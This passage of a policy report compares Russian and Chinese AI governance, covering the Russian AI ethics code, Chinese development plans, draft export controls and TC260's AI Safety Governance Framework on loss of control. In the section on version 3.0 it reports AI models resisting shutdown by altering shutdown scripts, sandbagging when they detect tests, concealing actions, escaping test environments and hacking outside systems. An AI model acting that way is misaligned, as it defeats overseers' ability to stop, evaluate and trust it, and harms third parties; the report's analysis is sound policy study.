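Two other clauses have more to do with human control than clause 2.9. Under clause 3.1, humans should supervise any AI system, to an extent that depends on its purpose. AI actors might, for example, record important human decisions or log what the system does. People should also be able to cancel or prevent the system's "socially and legally significant decisions and actions" at any stage of its life cycle, where reasonably applicable.

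"Any stage" includes development, so clause 3.1 covers a period that the state-control sentence in clause 2.9 does not. Clause 3.1 works well for a bank's AI that refuses loans, since a refusal clearly matters to the customer and an employee can reverse it, but less well for an AI that edits its successor's training program. The edit may have no social or legal significance when the AI makes it, even if it matters a great deal a year later. A developer could also argue that review is not reasonably applicable when the system makes thousands of edits an hour.

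Clause 3.2 forbids handing "responsible moral choice" to an AI system and requires that a person or a company always answer for the consequences of the system's work. If an AI system copied itself to servers abroad, its developer would still be responsible but might be unable to stop it.

The code has no prohibition on self-improvement comparable to clause 2.4, which rules out, from the design stage onwards, any AI system capable of purposefully harming people, property or the environment.

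### Who has signed, and what the commission does

By April 2026 the AI Alliance's website for the code listed 1,294 signatories. The number had passed 400 by mid-2024, and another 423 then signed at a single technology congress. Global Digital Forum's *From Principles to Practice* (2025) counts federal and regional government bodies among the signatories, along with more than 50 international companies. The AI Alliance's *AI Code of Ethics expands international recognition* (2025) reports that 33 organisations from 22 countries joined together in June 2025. Signing requires little of an organisation, so these figures are better evidence of the code's reach than of its effect.

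Each signatory appoints an ethics officer, who may be an existing employee. A commission admits new members, keeps the public register and issues recommendations. Its chair, Neznamov, is a managing director at Sberbank. The other 22 members listed on the website come mostly from companies, universities and industry bodies, and one is from the government's Analytical Center. Anybody can report an unethical use of AI to the commission and will receive a reply, but it publishes only the most important and frequent questions. One of its working groups checks whether signatories comply with the code.

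The commission has issued recommendations on algorithmic transparency, self-driving cars, recommender systems, and digital imitations of living, dead and invented people. There is a separate code for medicine and a draft code for education. *The White Paper on Ethics in AI* (AI Alliance, 2024), which came out of the commission's work, covers 42 questions, including whether an AI that offends someone should apologise in public, but none of them is about strong AI or self-improvement.

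Nothing in the working groups, recommendations or news items on the code's website applies clause 2.9 either. The commission may have answered a private enquiry about it. It may also have had few occasions to use the clause, since several of the main Russian models are adaptations of Chinese ones. Officials do cite other parts of the code. RT reported that in September 2026 Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Chernyshenko told a youth festival audience that people must remain responsible for decisions based on AI recommendations. He presented this as an extract from the code, and it corresponds to clause 3.2.

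### A safety rule or a claim by the state?

Clause 2.9 can be read as an early safety rule because of its heading, its reference to threats and its position. It is in a chapter on responsibility, alongside the clauses on precaution and on doing no harm. If the drafters had thought of strong AI mainly as a national asset, it would have fit more naturally in a later chapter, which covers help for Russia's AI industry, such as national code libraries and Russian private investment. There was also little public pressure in 2021 to mention recursive self-improvement, so somebody involved in the drafting probably took the idea seriously.

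The other reading, that the state was claiming a powerful technology for itself, depends mostly on the second sentence. That sentence is firmer than the first, gives no reason for state control, and does not require the state to test anything or stop a dangerous project. The Russian text also names the National Security Strategy among the documents the code takes into account.

Some outside commentary suggests the same, though it is about Russian AI ethics in general. Mikhailovsky and Seredkina (2025), in *Political Philosophy of Technology and Responsible Innovation in a Multipolar World*, describe ethics in Russia as partly a barrier against foreign standards and partly a way to legitimise reforms at home. *Russia China Alliance Would Build Artificial Intelligence for Dictators* (2024), an opinion piece in The Moscow Times, is harsher and links Putin's call to update the code to a wish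 for models that conform to the Kremlin's will. Its argument is about censorship and would apply to a simple chatbot as much as to strong AI.

Mikhailovsky and Seredkina also provide some evidence against the sovereignty reading. They list technological sovereignty among the values that could enrich the code in future, which suggests they find little of it there now. They call the code's ethical passages "largely declarative", which also fairly describes clause 2.9.

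The second sentence of Clause 2.9 claims state authority over the use of strong AI but not ownership of it, just as a government can license pharmacies without owning them. The clause does not reserve strong AI for state companies or forbid private work on it. Because the code is voluntary, it cannot give the state the authority the clause claims. The first sentence is a safety recommendation, with no procedure for following it. Both readings are therefore partly right, because each describes a different sentence.

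In 2021 the state was also funding research on strong AI. That October ITMO, one of the code's first signatories, received a federal grant of more than 1 billion roubles (about $14 million) for a centre called "Strong AI in Industry". The centre aimed for AI that matches the creative work of a professional such as an engineer or designer, which is less than the 2019 strategy meant by "strong AI". ITMO's first vice-rector, Daria Kozlova, welcomed the code as a way to settle the ethical principles before such technology arrived.

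The code's exclusion of military uses is the biggest problem with reading the clause as a safety measure. Armed forces would probably be among the first users of strong AI, and an accident with a military system could be as bad as one with a civil system. Under the code, the state would oversee what companies and universities do with strong AI, but not even a voluntary rule would cover the state's own military projects.

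## China's development plans: general AI as a national goal

The Chinese term for general AI, *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能), has appeared in national planning texts since 2017 as a research topic or a matter for attention. Their main targets are for the size of the AI industry and the spread of AI through the economy.

| Text | Issuing body | Wording on general AI | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
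| New Generation AI Development Plan, July 2017 | State Council (the cabinet) | Data-driven mathematical models and theories of general AI (literal translation) | Research line |
| Meeting readout, April 2023 | Politburo of the Communist Party | "pay attention to the development of AGI" | Matter for attention |
| Measures on general AI, 2023 | Beijing's city government | Growth of the "Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) sector" | Target for local industry |
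| "AI Plus" opinions, August 2025 | State Council | None in the section on overall goals | Not a headline goal |
| 15th Five-Year Plan, March 2026 | National People's Congress (the legislature) | "explore development paths of artificial general intelligence" | Research line |

A Politburo readout has no legal force, but officials treat it as an instruction from the country's leaders.

### The 2017 plan

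The State Council's *新一代人工智能发展规划* (New Generation AI Development Plan, 2017) set the goal of making China the world's main AI innovation centre by 2030. The term for general AI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, appears once in the full Chinese text, in a box of basic research topics. It comes last in the entry on big-data intelligence, after language understanding, creative AI and decisions with incomplete information.

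Even that one mention is ambiguous. *Tongyong* means "general" or "in common use", and Chinese has no spaces to show which words belong together. The line could refer to mathematical models of general AI, or to AI models that many people can use. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) has "common AI data models and theories", with "data" where the Chinese has "mathematical", so a search of the English text for "general intelligence" would miss the line. Further down the same box, *tongyong* describes computing methods for swarm intelligence (many people or machines solving a problem together), where it plainly means "common".

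The plan is more ambitious in a passage that doesn't use the term. It calls for hybrid systems of people and machines whose learning and thinking would, in DigiChina's translation, "approach or exceed human intelligence levels". A doctor working with a diagnostic program would be a modest example. Such a system is not AGI in the usual sense, because a person is part of it.

The numerical targets were for the core AI industry, which was to exceed 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030. Another goal for 2025 was a breakthrough in AI with "autonomous learning ability". This phrase refers to ordinary learning, and the full text contains nothing on recursive self-improvement.

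The plan also does not describe a system that people can no longer stop, although one phrase comes close. Its list of international problems for further study includes *jiqiren yihua*, literally "robot alienation". In Marxist writing, alienation can mean that something people have made comes to dominate them, so the drafters may have been thinking of machines that turn against their makers, but they did not explain the phrase. On risk, they instructed officials to concentrate on jobs in the near term and on social ethics in the long term.

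In the plan, the State Council admitted that China lagged in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. It still expected foreign help in closing the gap, offering support to Chinese companies buying firms abroad and encouraging foreign companies to open research centres in China.

### The Politburo and Beijing in 2023

In late April 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, the Politburo addressed general AI at its quarterly meeting on the economy. According to the South China Morning Post's *China's leadership wants to embrace AI advances but also control risks*, the official readout called for attention to AGI and for officials to "take risk prevention into account". In *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, written for the research organisation GovAI, Fynn Heide considers this a change of direction and points out that the 2017 plan and the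 documents after it rarely mentioned general systems.

It is less clear what the Politburo meant by the term. The South China Morning Post describes AGI as "a more powerful version of current AI technologies", which would include any chatbot more capable than current ones. If the leaders meant something similar, they were reacting to ChatGPT and had not necessarily made AGI, in the usual sense, a goal.

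The same question arises with the measures that Beijing's city government published that year. The city's own English version gives the main objective as "sustainable growth" of the AGI sector (Beijing Municipal Government, 2023). CSET's translation of a later city plan, *Beijing Municipal Action Plan to Promote “AI+” (2024-2025)* (2024), also mentions the measures by title, but there the title refers to "General Purpose Artificial Intelligence".

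If the term means "AGI", China's capital has made human-level AI a goal of local policy. If it means "general-purpose AI", the city is only saying that it will help companies such as chatbot developers. The second reading fits better. Nobody had AGI to sell in 2023, so there was no AGI sector to grow, but Beijing did have companies building large models. The first group of measures covers computing power, which those companies needed immediately. The official English version uses "AGI", but the city may have chosen that term because investors abroad would recognise it.

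Heide found that policymakers saw computing power as a major obstacle to general AI. The Beijing Municipal Government's companion plan, *Accelerating Development of a Globally Influential Artificial Intelligence Innovation Hub* (2023), accordingly prioritizes independent innovation and self-reliance. The measures themselves include "risk prevention" among their aims.

### Xi's remarks and "AI Plus" in 2025

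On 25 April 2025 the Politburo held a study session on AI, at which a professor from Xi'an Jiaotong University lectured and Xi Jinping then spoke. It was the first on AI since 2018, according to CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). The title of the official Chinese summary mentions self-reliance first, then an emphasis on applications.

Xi acknowledged that China still had weaknesses in basic theory and key technologies. He called for a concentrated effort on high-end chips and basic software, and for AI hardware and software that are *zizhu kekong*, "independent and controllable". CSET notes that he also asked for new laws and regulations and for monitoring of AI's dangers. He said that China must keep the initiative in developing and governing AI, a claim to both self-sufficiency and a say over the rules.

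Like *anquan*, the word *kekong* ("controllable") has more than one meaning. In *zizhu kekong* it refers to supply, so a chip is controllable if no foreign government can stop China from getting it. In the 2017 plan, which called for "safe, reliable, and controllable" development of AI, the meaning is closer to human control over the technology. A Chinese model running on Chinese chips could be controllable in Xi's sense, which concerns supply, and still behave in ways its developers could not stop. Frequent use of the word in Chinese plans is therefore weak evidence of concern about loss of control.

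Four months later the State Council issued its opinions on "AI Plus", a programme for using AI throughout the economy and society. ("Opinions" are a standard type of government directive in China.) They support research along several technical paths, as the summary in CSET's *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025) notes, but the overall goals are about use. In the Chinese text, the adoption rate of new smart devices, AI agents and similar applications should exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, though the goals do not specify whether these are percentages of people, companies or something else. By 2035 China should have entered a new stage of the "intelligent economy and intelligent society".

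These targets matter for human control even if AGI never arrives, because they include AI agents. If a district office lets an agent approve routine building permits, for example, someone has to be able to notice and reverse a run of bad approvals, and this becomes harder as more offices do the same. The opinions list "safe and controllable" among their guiding principles, but the overall goals give figures for adoption and none for safety or controllability.

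Local governments have adopted these targets. Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026), the city's July 2026 AI plan, repeats the target of more than 90% by 2030 and adds a local target of over 250 billion yuan for the core industry.

### The 2026 five-year plan

The 15th Five-Year Plan covers 2026 to 2030. The draft that the government submitted on 5 March 2026 already contained the line on general AI, and Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026) gives the English term as "artificial general intelligence". The final Chinese text keeps the line, in a sentence that also encourages work on AI agents, robots and swarm intelligence.

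The case for translating the term as AGI is stronger here than for Beijing's measures. The next sentence in the plan calls for general-purpose large models (*tongyong da moxing*) to develop in step with models for particular industries. Chinese companies already sell general-purpose models, so planners would have little need to explore a path to them. They probably meant something that does not exist yet, though they did not define it.

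*What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance*, by the research firm Trivium China, calls this the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. The 2017 plan contains the same six characters, so this is true only if the earlier line meant something else or was too obscure to count. Trivium China also considers "explore" a cautious word, which suggests to the firm that the government is not convinced that larger versions of current models are the only route to general AI, or that it does not want to base national strategy on a disputed concept.

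The plan is much firmer about self-reliance. It calls for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in fields including integrated circuits and basic software, and it repeats Xi's phrase about independent and controllable hardware and software. National spending on research and development is to grow by more than 7% a year on average.

The provisions on AI risk are broad. They include a system for managing risk throughout an AI system's life, with monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The abuses named alongside them are data misuse, deepfakes and leaks of private information, all of which people commit with AI. Emergency response could also deal with an AI system that nobody can stop, a danger that China's AI Safety Governance Framework addresses more directly.

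### A drive for AGI, or for adoption?

Some analysts see these plans as a state drive to build AGI. Others think the government mainly wants AI used in factories, hospitals and offices, and treats AGI as a distant research question.

*China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes the first view. Its best evidence is that the goal appears in a five-year plan. A reply to the post points out that such plans set priorities at the highest level, and that these priorities usually affect officials' chances of promotion. A research topic listed in a box in a 2017 document did not have that backing. The five-year plan also provides for a study of whether to build very large computing clusters, which a developer would need to train a frontier model.

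The wording weakens this evidence because an instruction to "explore" something, unlike a target for adoption, gives a promotion committee no way to measure a mayor's performance. The post itself notes that AGI gets less than half a sentence in a 140-page document. The plan only calls for an assessment of the case for the clusters, and the same section includes a goal of making computing cheaper for small businesses.

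The translation is also disputed. Another comment cites an article arguing that the term in the 2017 plan is better translated as "general-purpose". That is plausible for the 2017 plan but less convincing for the 2026 plan, which has a separate expression for general-purpose models.

*China's next five-year bet on AI*, by Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a German institute that studies China, is closer to the second view. It sums up the plan as self-reliance, diffusion "and a lot of hype". The strongest support for this view is that the government set numerical targets and dates for adoption, and that Chongqing then copied them. Xi's emphasis on applications also supports it.

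Someone who believes China is pushing for AGI could reply that adoption is easier to count than research progress, so it would dominate the targets whatever the leaders wanted most. Widespread use also brings developers money and data they can use to build more capable models. And if Trivium China is right that the government doubts there is only one route to general AI, the government's interest in robots and swarm intelligence may be part of a search for other routes. Arcesati herself thinks Beijing regards AI as unlike any other general-purpose technology.

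The published texts better support the second view. They require officials to spread AI by a certain year but treat general AI as a research aim with no deadline. The two goals are compatible, and a secret programme would not appear in a public plan. A deadline, a responsible ministry or a separate budget for general AI would be good reason to change this assessment.

### The draft export controls of October 2026

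For most of this period the Chinese government worried about technology it could not get from abroad, but it now also wants to avoid losing technology of its own. The five-year plan called for better export controls, and on 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries published a draft revision of the catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with permission. Unlike a plan, the revised catalogue will bind private exporters once it is final.

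The draft export controls have 40 new entries, 23 of them on AI and the rest on biomedicine and solar power. They would prohibit exports under 14 entries and restrict them under the other 26. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, describes two of the prohibitions. One covers the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data. The other covers AI agents that serve critical information infrastructure, national defence or core government work.

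The new entries do not appear to be in force yet. *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (EconoTimes, 2026) still described the list as a proposal on 29 October, and there was no sign of a final version by early December. A Fortune headline, *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (Chan, 2026), gives the opposite impression. However, exporters have had to register some transfers in advance since the day the draft came out.

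The official explanations combine protecting technology with safety. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that the revision is routine and not aimed at any country. Analysts quoted by Global Times speak of preventing "the outflow of core technologies", while Chan's headline mentions official concern about "misuse and abuse". The two prohibitions fit the aim of protecting technology better, because they depend on whose data went into a model and whom an agent works for. Neither would cover a model that was very good at cyberattacks but had learned from ordinary data, though one of the other entries might.

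According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through a programming interface, which lets a customer's software send requests to a model running elsewhere. An insurer in Jakarta could therefore keep sending its claims to a restricted model in China, but installing that model on its own servers would come under the controls.

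This arrangement lets the Chinese developer shut down the model, creating the kind of dependence on foreigners that Putin warned Russians about. It may also improve safety, since a developer can shut down a model in its own data centre more easily than a copy on somebody else's servers. That benefit does not extend to technology already released as open source, which AsiaOne reports is exempt.

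## China's AI Safety Governance Framework: loss of control as a named risk

China's development plans treat general AI as a research aim and contain little about systems that people can no longer stop. The AI Safety Governance Framework addresses that danger directly. It is a non-binding catalogue of AI risks and countermeasures from TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, which has published a new version every September since 2024. The first version already listed AI that tries to seize control from people. The second added a principle on preventing loss of control, and the third, from September 2026, names recursive self-improvement.

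### Human control before the framework

The office that carries out the State Council's 2017 AI plan set up an expert committee on governance, which published eight principles in June 2019 in *新一代人工智能治理原则* (Governance Principles for New Generation AI, 2019). One of the committee's stated aims was to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable". The principle headed "safe and controllable" calls for AI systems to become steadily more transparent, explainable, reliable and controllable. These are qualities of a product, and the principle does not specify who may exercise control.

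The same committee was more specific in its ethical norms of September 2021. Under these norms, people should have the right to refuse an AI service, to leave an interaction with AI and to halt an AI system at any time. The clause ends with the aim of keeping AI "always under human control". Read literally, the clause would let a bank's customer halt the bank's loan software, so the committee presumably had operators in mind as well as users. Both texts are ethical guidance without legal force.

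### Version 1.0: the last of 26 risks

TC260 published its *AI Safety Governance Framework* on 9 September 2024, with an official English text. The framework sorts 26 risks into those inherent in the technology and those that arise from its use. The last one listed is "AI becoming uncontrollable in the future". According to this clause, AI might acquire outside resources on its own, replicate itself, become self-aware, seek external power and try to seize control from humans.

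The list combines things that laboratories can test for, such as a model copying itself to another machine, with self-awareness, which they have no agreed way to test. Whether a model is self-aware would hardly matter to the people trying to stop it, because a program that spreads to rented servers to get more computing power for its task is just as hard to switch off either way.

A table at the end of version 1.0 pairs each risk with technical countermeasures. For uncontrollable AI it lists only one, "high-efficient emergency management and control measures" for AI systems in key sectors such as government departments and critical infrastructure. A power company, for example, would need a way to take its AI dispatcher offline. The measure would not obviously cover a research laboratory whose experimental model had begun to copy itself, though a laboratory is a likely place for loss of control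 to start.

Other parts of the framework are more useful here, although it does not link them to loss of control. It proposes registering AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities exceed a threshold, for which it gives no figure, and requiring protection from the design stage onwards. It says developers should test models in sandboxes (isolated environments) and be able to return a commercial product to an earlier version. Users in key sectors should keep AI under human control, record when they reject its decisions, and be ready to switch quickly to human or traditional methods after an accident.

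Tsinghua University's *人工智能风险相关术语研究（二）* (Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks, Part II, 2025) found no established definition in Chinese literature of *shikong* (loss of control) as applied to AI. It distinguishes between two senses of the word, a machine failing to work as its rules or users require and people losing the ability to direct and manage it. Version 1.0 contains both, since an earlier clause refers to loss of control in self-driving cars and medical diagnosis after improper use or an outside attack. A car that swerves because someone has tampered with its sensors is out of control only in the first sense if a person can still shut off the engine.

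### What version 2.0 changed

TC260 released version 2.0 of the framework on 15 September 2025. Its preface attributes the update to technical breakthroughs "beyond expectation", as quoted in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), an article in the state-run China Daily. These breakthroughs included reasoning models and small, efficient open-source models that many more people could run.

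| Subject | Version 1.0 (2024) | Version 2.0 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Category of uncontrollable AI | Ethical risks of using AI | "Derivative" risks, a new category for wider effects on society |
| Acquiring resources, self-replication, self-awareness, seeking power | All four | All four |
| How it might come about | Fast development of AI | A sudden, unexpected leap in intelligence |
| Principle on loss of control | None | Trustworthy application and prevention of loss of control |
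| Means of stopping a system | Emergency controls in key sectors | Human control at critical stages, circuit breakers, one-click control |
| Chemical, biological and nuclear weapons | AI lowers the skill that non-experts need | The same, with an explanation of where models get the knowledge |
| Open-source models | Flaws in foundation models spread to products built on them | The same for open-source models, and criminals can train "malicious models" |
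| Grading of risk | Grading of AI systems proposed | Three factors and five levels |
| Safety guidelines | Arranged by type of actor | Arranged by stage of the AI life cycle |

Version 1.0 already included AI-assisted weapons and uncontrollable AI, although Hong Yanqing, a law professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, gave them as examples when he credited version 2.0 with bringing existential risks into policy, as Sheehan and Singer report. Version 2.0's passage on uncontrollable AI adds the possibility of "sudden, beyond-expectation 'leaps' in intelligence", in China Daily's English. That resembles the outcome I. J. Good expected from machines that design better machines, but the quoted passage gives no mechanism for the leap, so it does not mention recursive self-improvement.

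The principle is the larger change because it makes preventing loss of control, previously a remote possibility at the end of a list, one of the aims of the whole framework. Hong says the principle is meant to prevent "runaway risks" to humanity's survival and keep people in charge of AI. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory called this a "major leap" in the logic of governance, in a commentary on the internet regulator's website.

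Several measures support the principle:

- A new appendix on trustworthy AI asks for a human control system at critical stages of an AI system, so that "humans retain the final decision-making authority".
- The appendix also covers value alignment, which means training a model to act in line with human values.
- For "extreme situations", the drafters suggest circuit breakers and one-click control.

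A circuit breaker cuts a system off automatically when it crosses a set limit. An online shop could use one to block its purchasing agent once it spends 10,000 yuan in an hour. One-click control requires a person to notice a problem and act. Both work well for a system that runs in one place and cannot interfere with the switch. They would do little against an agent that had already copied itself elsewhere, so developers would also need to detect attempts at copying.

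Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, from a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, compares version 1.0 to a declaration and version 2.0 to an instruction manual. According to the article, the new safety guidelines contain over 30 measures, from version rollback during research to keeping logs during operation. The comparison slightly understates version 1.0, which already had rollback and detailed testing guidelines, but version 2.0 makes it easier for an engineer to see what to do at each stage.

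The framework's drafters may have written about catastrophic risk partly for foreign readers. The first two versions both came with official English translations, and the stated purpose of version 1.0 was to implement China's Global AI Governance Initiative. Sheehan and Singer nevertheless think the main audience is Chinese. The regulator launched version 2.0 at its annual Cybersecurity Week, a domestic event, instead of at the United Nations the following week, and in practice the document has so far been used to guide Chinese standards.

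### How the grading works

Version 2.0 grades a risk by the setting in which the AI is used, the AI's level of intelligence and the scale of use. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* lists the five levels as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. The drafters want each sector's regulator to adapt the system to its own field.

Suppose a translation app has 100 million users and an AI agent operates the valves of one city's waterworks. The app scores high on scale, though a bad translation usually does little harm. The agent has only one customer, but its setting would raise its grade because a mistake could leave the city without clean water. Both grades would also depend on the system's level of intelligence. Russia's 2026 AI law has no comparable grading.

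Two of the three factors concern use, so the grading could understate the risk of loss of control. Before release, a frontier model might be working only for its developer, perhaps writing the training software for its successor. Its scale of use would be tiny and its setting an ordinary office. A regulator who averaged the three factors could give the model a modest grade while recursive self-improvement was happening. Registration above a capability threshold, as version 1.0 proposed, would be a better way to catch such a model.

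### Weapons knowledge and open models

The weapons clause in version 2.0 concerns misuse by people. Its title refers to "loss of control" over knowledge of nuclear, chemical and other weapons, meaning the state's control over dangerous knowledge. Version 2.0 explains that broad training data may contain basic knowledge about such weapons, and that some systems add retrieval-augmented generation, which means looking up documents while composing an answer. Extremists could use the combination to learn how to design and make a weapon.

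Sheehan and Singer describe the passage as perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that training a modern model involves such dual-use knowledge. They also cite the main countermeasure, keeping sensitive material on these weapons out of the training data. Version 1.0 already included that measure in almost the same words and also proposed tracing who uses AI systems and for what, so the 2025 version mostly added explanation.

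Open models make both measures harder to apply. A company that offers a model only through its own website can watch for suspicious requests and close accounts, but once it publishes the weights (the model's parameters), anyone can run a copy privately and retrain it on the missing material. Sheehan and Singer consider version 2.0 the first authoritative Chinese discussion of risks from open-weight models. They find its remedy unsatisfying because it is limited to better assessment of how flaws spread from one model to others.

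TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes the problem more exactly. It says that users can remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safeguards, and that the developer cannot repair every copy at once. The same clause criticises closed models because outsiders cannot easily audit their safety rules and users cannot adjust them. China has an interest in presenting the comparison this way, because its companies publish many of the leading open models while the strongest American models are closed, but the points are sound. Openness lets outside researchers inspect a model for hidden faults, and it also lets criminals remove the model's safeguards.

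### Ideology, chips and runaway AI on one list

All of these dangers come under *anquan*, the Chinese word for both safety and security. The first risk of AI use in version 1.0 concerns false or harmful content and includes threats to "ideological security". Another is "cognitive warfare", in which someone uses AI to spread fake news, interfere in another country's affairs or shape public values. The closing table lists three technical countermeasures for cognitive warfare and one for uncontrollable AI. These counts are only a rough sign of priorities, but they fit with the rest of Chinese AI regulation. According to Sheehan and Singer, the main driver of the binding rules so far has been controlling politically sensitive content.

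Versions 1.0 and 3.0 also count export restrictions by "certain countries" as an AI risk, because such restrictions can cut China off from chips, software and tools. *Anquan* therefore covers a country's inability to buy processors, which is a matter of technological sovereignty, as well as its inability to stop its own AI. Version 1.0 also had a general principle of safeguarding "national sovereignty, security and development interests". The principles in version 3.0 still refer to national security but no longer mention sovereignty.

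Some measures serve both political control and human control of AI. Value alignment could mean training a model to accept being switched off or, equally, training it to avoid criticising the Communist Party. One clause in version 3.0 describes false or biased training data as harming a model's value alignment and possibly leading it to produce illegal information. A developer could therefore report progress on alignment without making its model any easier to stop.

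Sheehan and Singer link the two concerns because AI that escaped human control would also escape the Party's control. This gives the leadership its own reason to take loss of control seriously, but it also gives officials a reason to focus on censorship, where they have long experience and can measure results.

### Version 3.0: agents and recursive self-improvement

The 2026 edition came out on 14 September at the opening of Cybersecurity Week in Jinan. The legal scholar Wen Yuheng told the state broadcaster that the edition's biggest change is its attention to AI agents (央视新闻, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026). He said that large models had moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks since late 2025, and that what an agent does online now has effects in the physical world. The edition has separate sections on agents and on robots, and an appendix on managing the risks of agents.

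The preface says AI already shows a self-accelerating trend, in which models and algorithms learn and optimise by themselves and undergo "recursive self-improvement" (*ziwo digui tisheng*). It raises the question of whether the technology's speed and direction might exceed what people can foresee and control, and calls for attention and vigilance. Unlike "self-learning" in the Russian strategy, this counts as a mention of recursive self-improvement, because it concerns AI that speeds up the development of AI. The Russian ethics code also uses the term, in a clause title, but the Chinese framework connects it to loss of control and treats it as already under way.

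The preface calls for "attention and vigilance" but does not specify who should act or what they should do. A company could comply just by following developments in AI. A more specific rule might require developers to report how much of their research AI performs, or to have people approve changes to a training method.

The 2024 edition described loss of control as a risk for "the future", whereas Version 3.0 also includes a box of behaviour that the industry has reported in existing models. Some models refused to shut down and altered or disabled the shutdown script to continue a task. Others detected that they were in a test and deliberately performed worse, or concealed what they had done. Some also escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into real outside systems to improve their test scores.

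These cases raise problems for the remedies in version 2.0. One-click control is of little use if the model can edit the program that runs it, so the switch has to be somewhere the model cannot reach, such as the power supply or a separate computer. Testing before release also becomes less reliable if a model can recognise the test. The drafters acknowledge both problems, describing the behaviour as a new challenge to people's ability to control and interrupt AI and to the effectiveness of safety evaluations.

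The AI Safety Governance Framework lists this behaviour among the risks inherent in models, alongside invented facts, rather than among the long-term effects on society. A separate clause covers agents that launch cyberattacks while pursuing a legitimate task. For example, a company might ask an agent to collect prices from a competitor's public website, and the agent might break into the competitor's database because that is quicker. Rules against malicious users would not prevent such an attack, because nobody intended it. The framework still lists full escape from human control among the derivative risks.

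The principle on loss of control now begins with agents and calls for a system of laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. It ends with the aim of keeping AI "always under human control", the phrase used in the 2021 norms. Elsewhere, the principles add human survival and development to the interests that call for prompt action when a risk threatens them. They also propose studying common norms for catastrophic AI risks. But the same chapter makes AI innovation the first priority.

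### Who stands behind it

The framework comes from bodies close to the state. To produce version 2.0, the national computer emergency response centre, which deals with cyberattacks, organised AI institutions, research institutes and companies under the guidance of the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. The acknowledgements include Alibaba and Huawei. In its announcement, translated by Geopolitechs, the regulator calls version 2.0 a technical document of the standards committee. For version 3.0, the committee worked with the regulator's own data and technology centre and the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, among others, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the official notice on Xinhua's website.

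The framework's formal issuer is a standards committee, and the text has neither the form nor the force of a government regulation. State media sometimes make it sound weightier by attributing it directly to the government. In Science and Technology Daily, Lin's *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (2025) says the Chinese government drafted version 2.0, and China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) says the government issued version 3.0. These accounts fairly reflect the government's backing but not the document's formal status.

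In his interview, Wen described the framework as a yardstick. It is not compulsory, but regulators can use it when inspecting a company, and a company that follows it may earn customers' trust. A start-up that ignored the advice on emergency controls would break no law by doing so, but if its AI agent then wiped a client's records, officials could use the framework to identify the precautions the start-up had failed to take.

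### What has become enforceable

Labels for AI-generated content are the best example of a proposal that became a requirement. Version 1.0 called for explicit labels, such as a visible notice on a video, and implicit ones, such as a marker in the file's data. Sheehan and Singer report that labelling standards have since taken effect. Rules on chatbots that imitate people followed in July 2026, according to *网信产业动态周报* (2026), a weekly digest for the technology industry. Version 2.0 had listed emotional dependence on such products as a risk.

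Other follow-up work is still voluntary or in draft:

- In January 2026 TC260's draft *人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (General Guide to the Security of AI Applications) went out for comment. Two state banks, the health commission's statistics centre and Huawei were among the drafters.
- In June 2026 the committee commissioned three more cybersecurity standards, according to 植德律师事务所's *人工智能月刊* (2026), a law firm's monthly bulletin. They are "recommended" standards, which companies may ignore unless a law or contract makes them compulsory.
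- The financial regulator issued guidance that month on the safe development and use of AI in banking and insurance, the kind of sector-by-sector work that the framework encourages.

Ethics review comes closer to controlling research itself. Trial rules in force since December 2023, before the first framework, require organisations to submit sensitive research to an ethics committee. Outside experts must conduct a second review of some projects, including highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings with safety or health risks. An AI that adjusts patients' medication by itself would need that second review. A general coding agent might not, even if it could improve its own successor, because its setting looks harmless.

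The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, ranks highest of these texts. Its new article on AI commits the state to supporting research and computing infrastructure, improving ethics rules, and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. The article gives regulators a legal basis for further rules but sets no test that a developer must pass. The national emergency plan of early 2025 also lists AI security among the matters officials must prepare for. It places duties on government bodies, which would have to respond to a runaway system, but not on the company that built the system.

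Chinese companies have also made safety commitments. IT之家's *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (2025), a technology news report, describes a set presented in Shanghai in July 2025, which adds the prevention of frontier AI risks and international cooperation to an earlier set from December 2024. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, plans to encourage compliance through disclosure and testing. Like the Russian ethics code, the commitments are not legally binding.

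### Do the words constrain developers?

Sceptics can point out that the strongest language appears in a non-binding document. Sheehan and Singer themselves judge that China still gives development more weight than risk, in rhetoric and in practice. Geopolitechs adds that after issuing its rules on generative AI, the internet regulator did not rush to issue new binding rules and kept its influence by updating the framework each year. A developer could take this as a sign that it will not soon have to prove that its models can be stopped.

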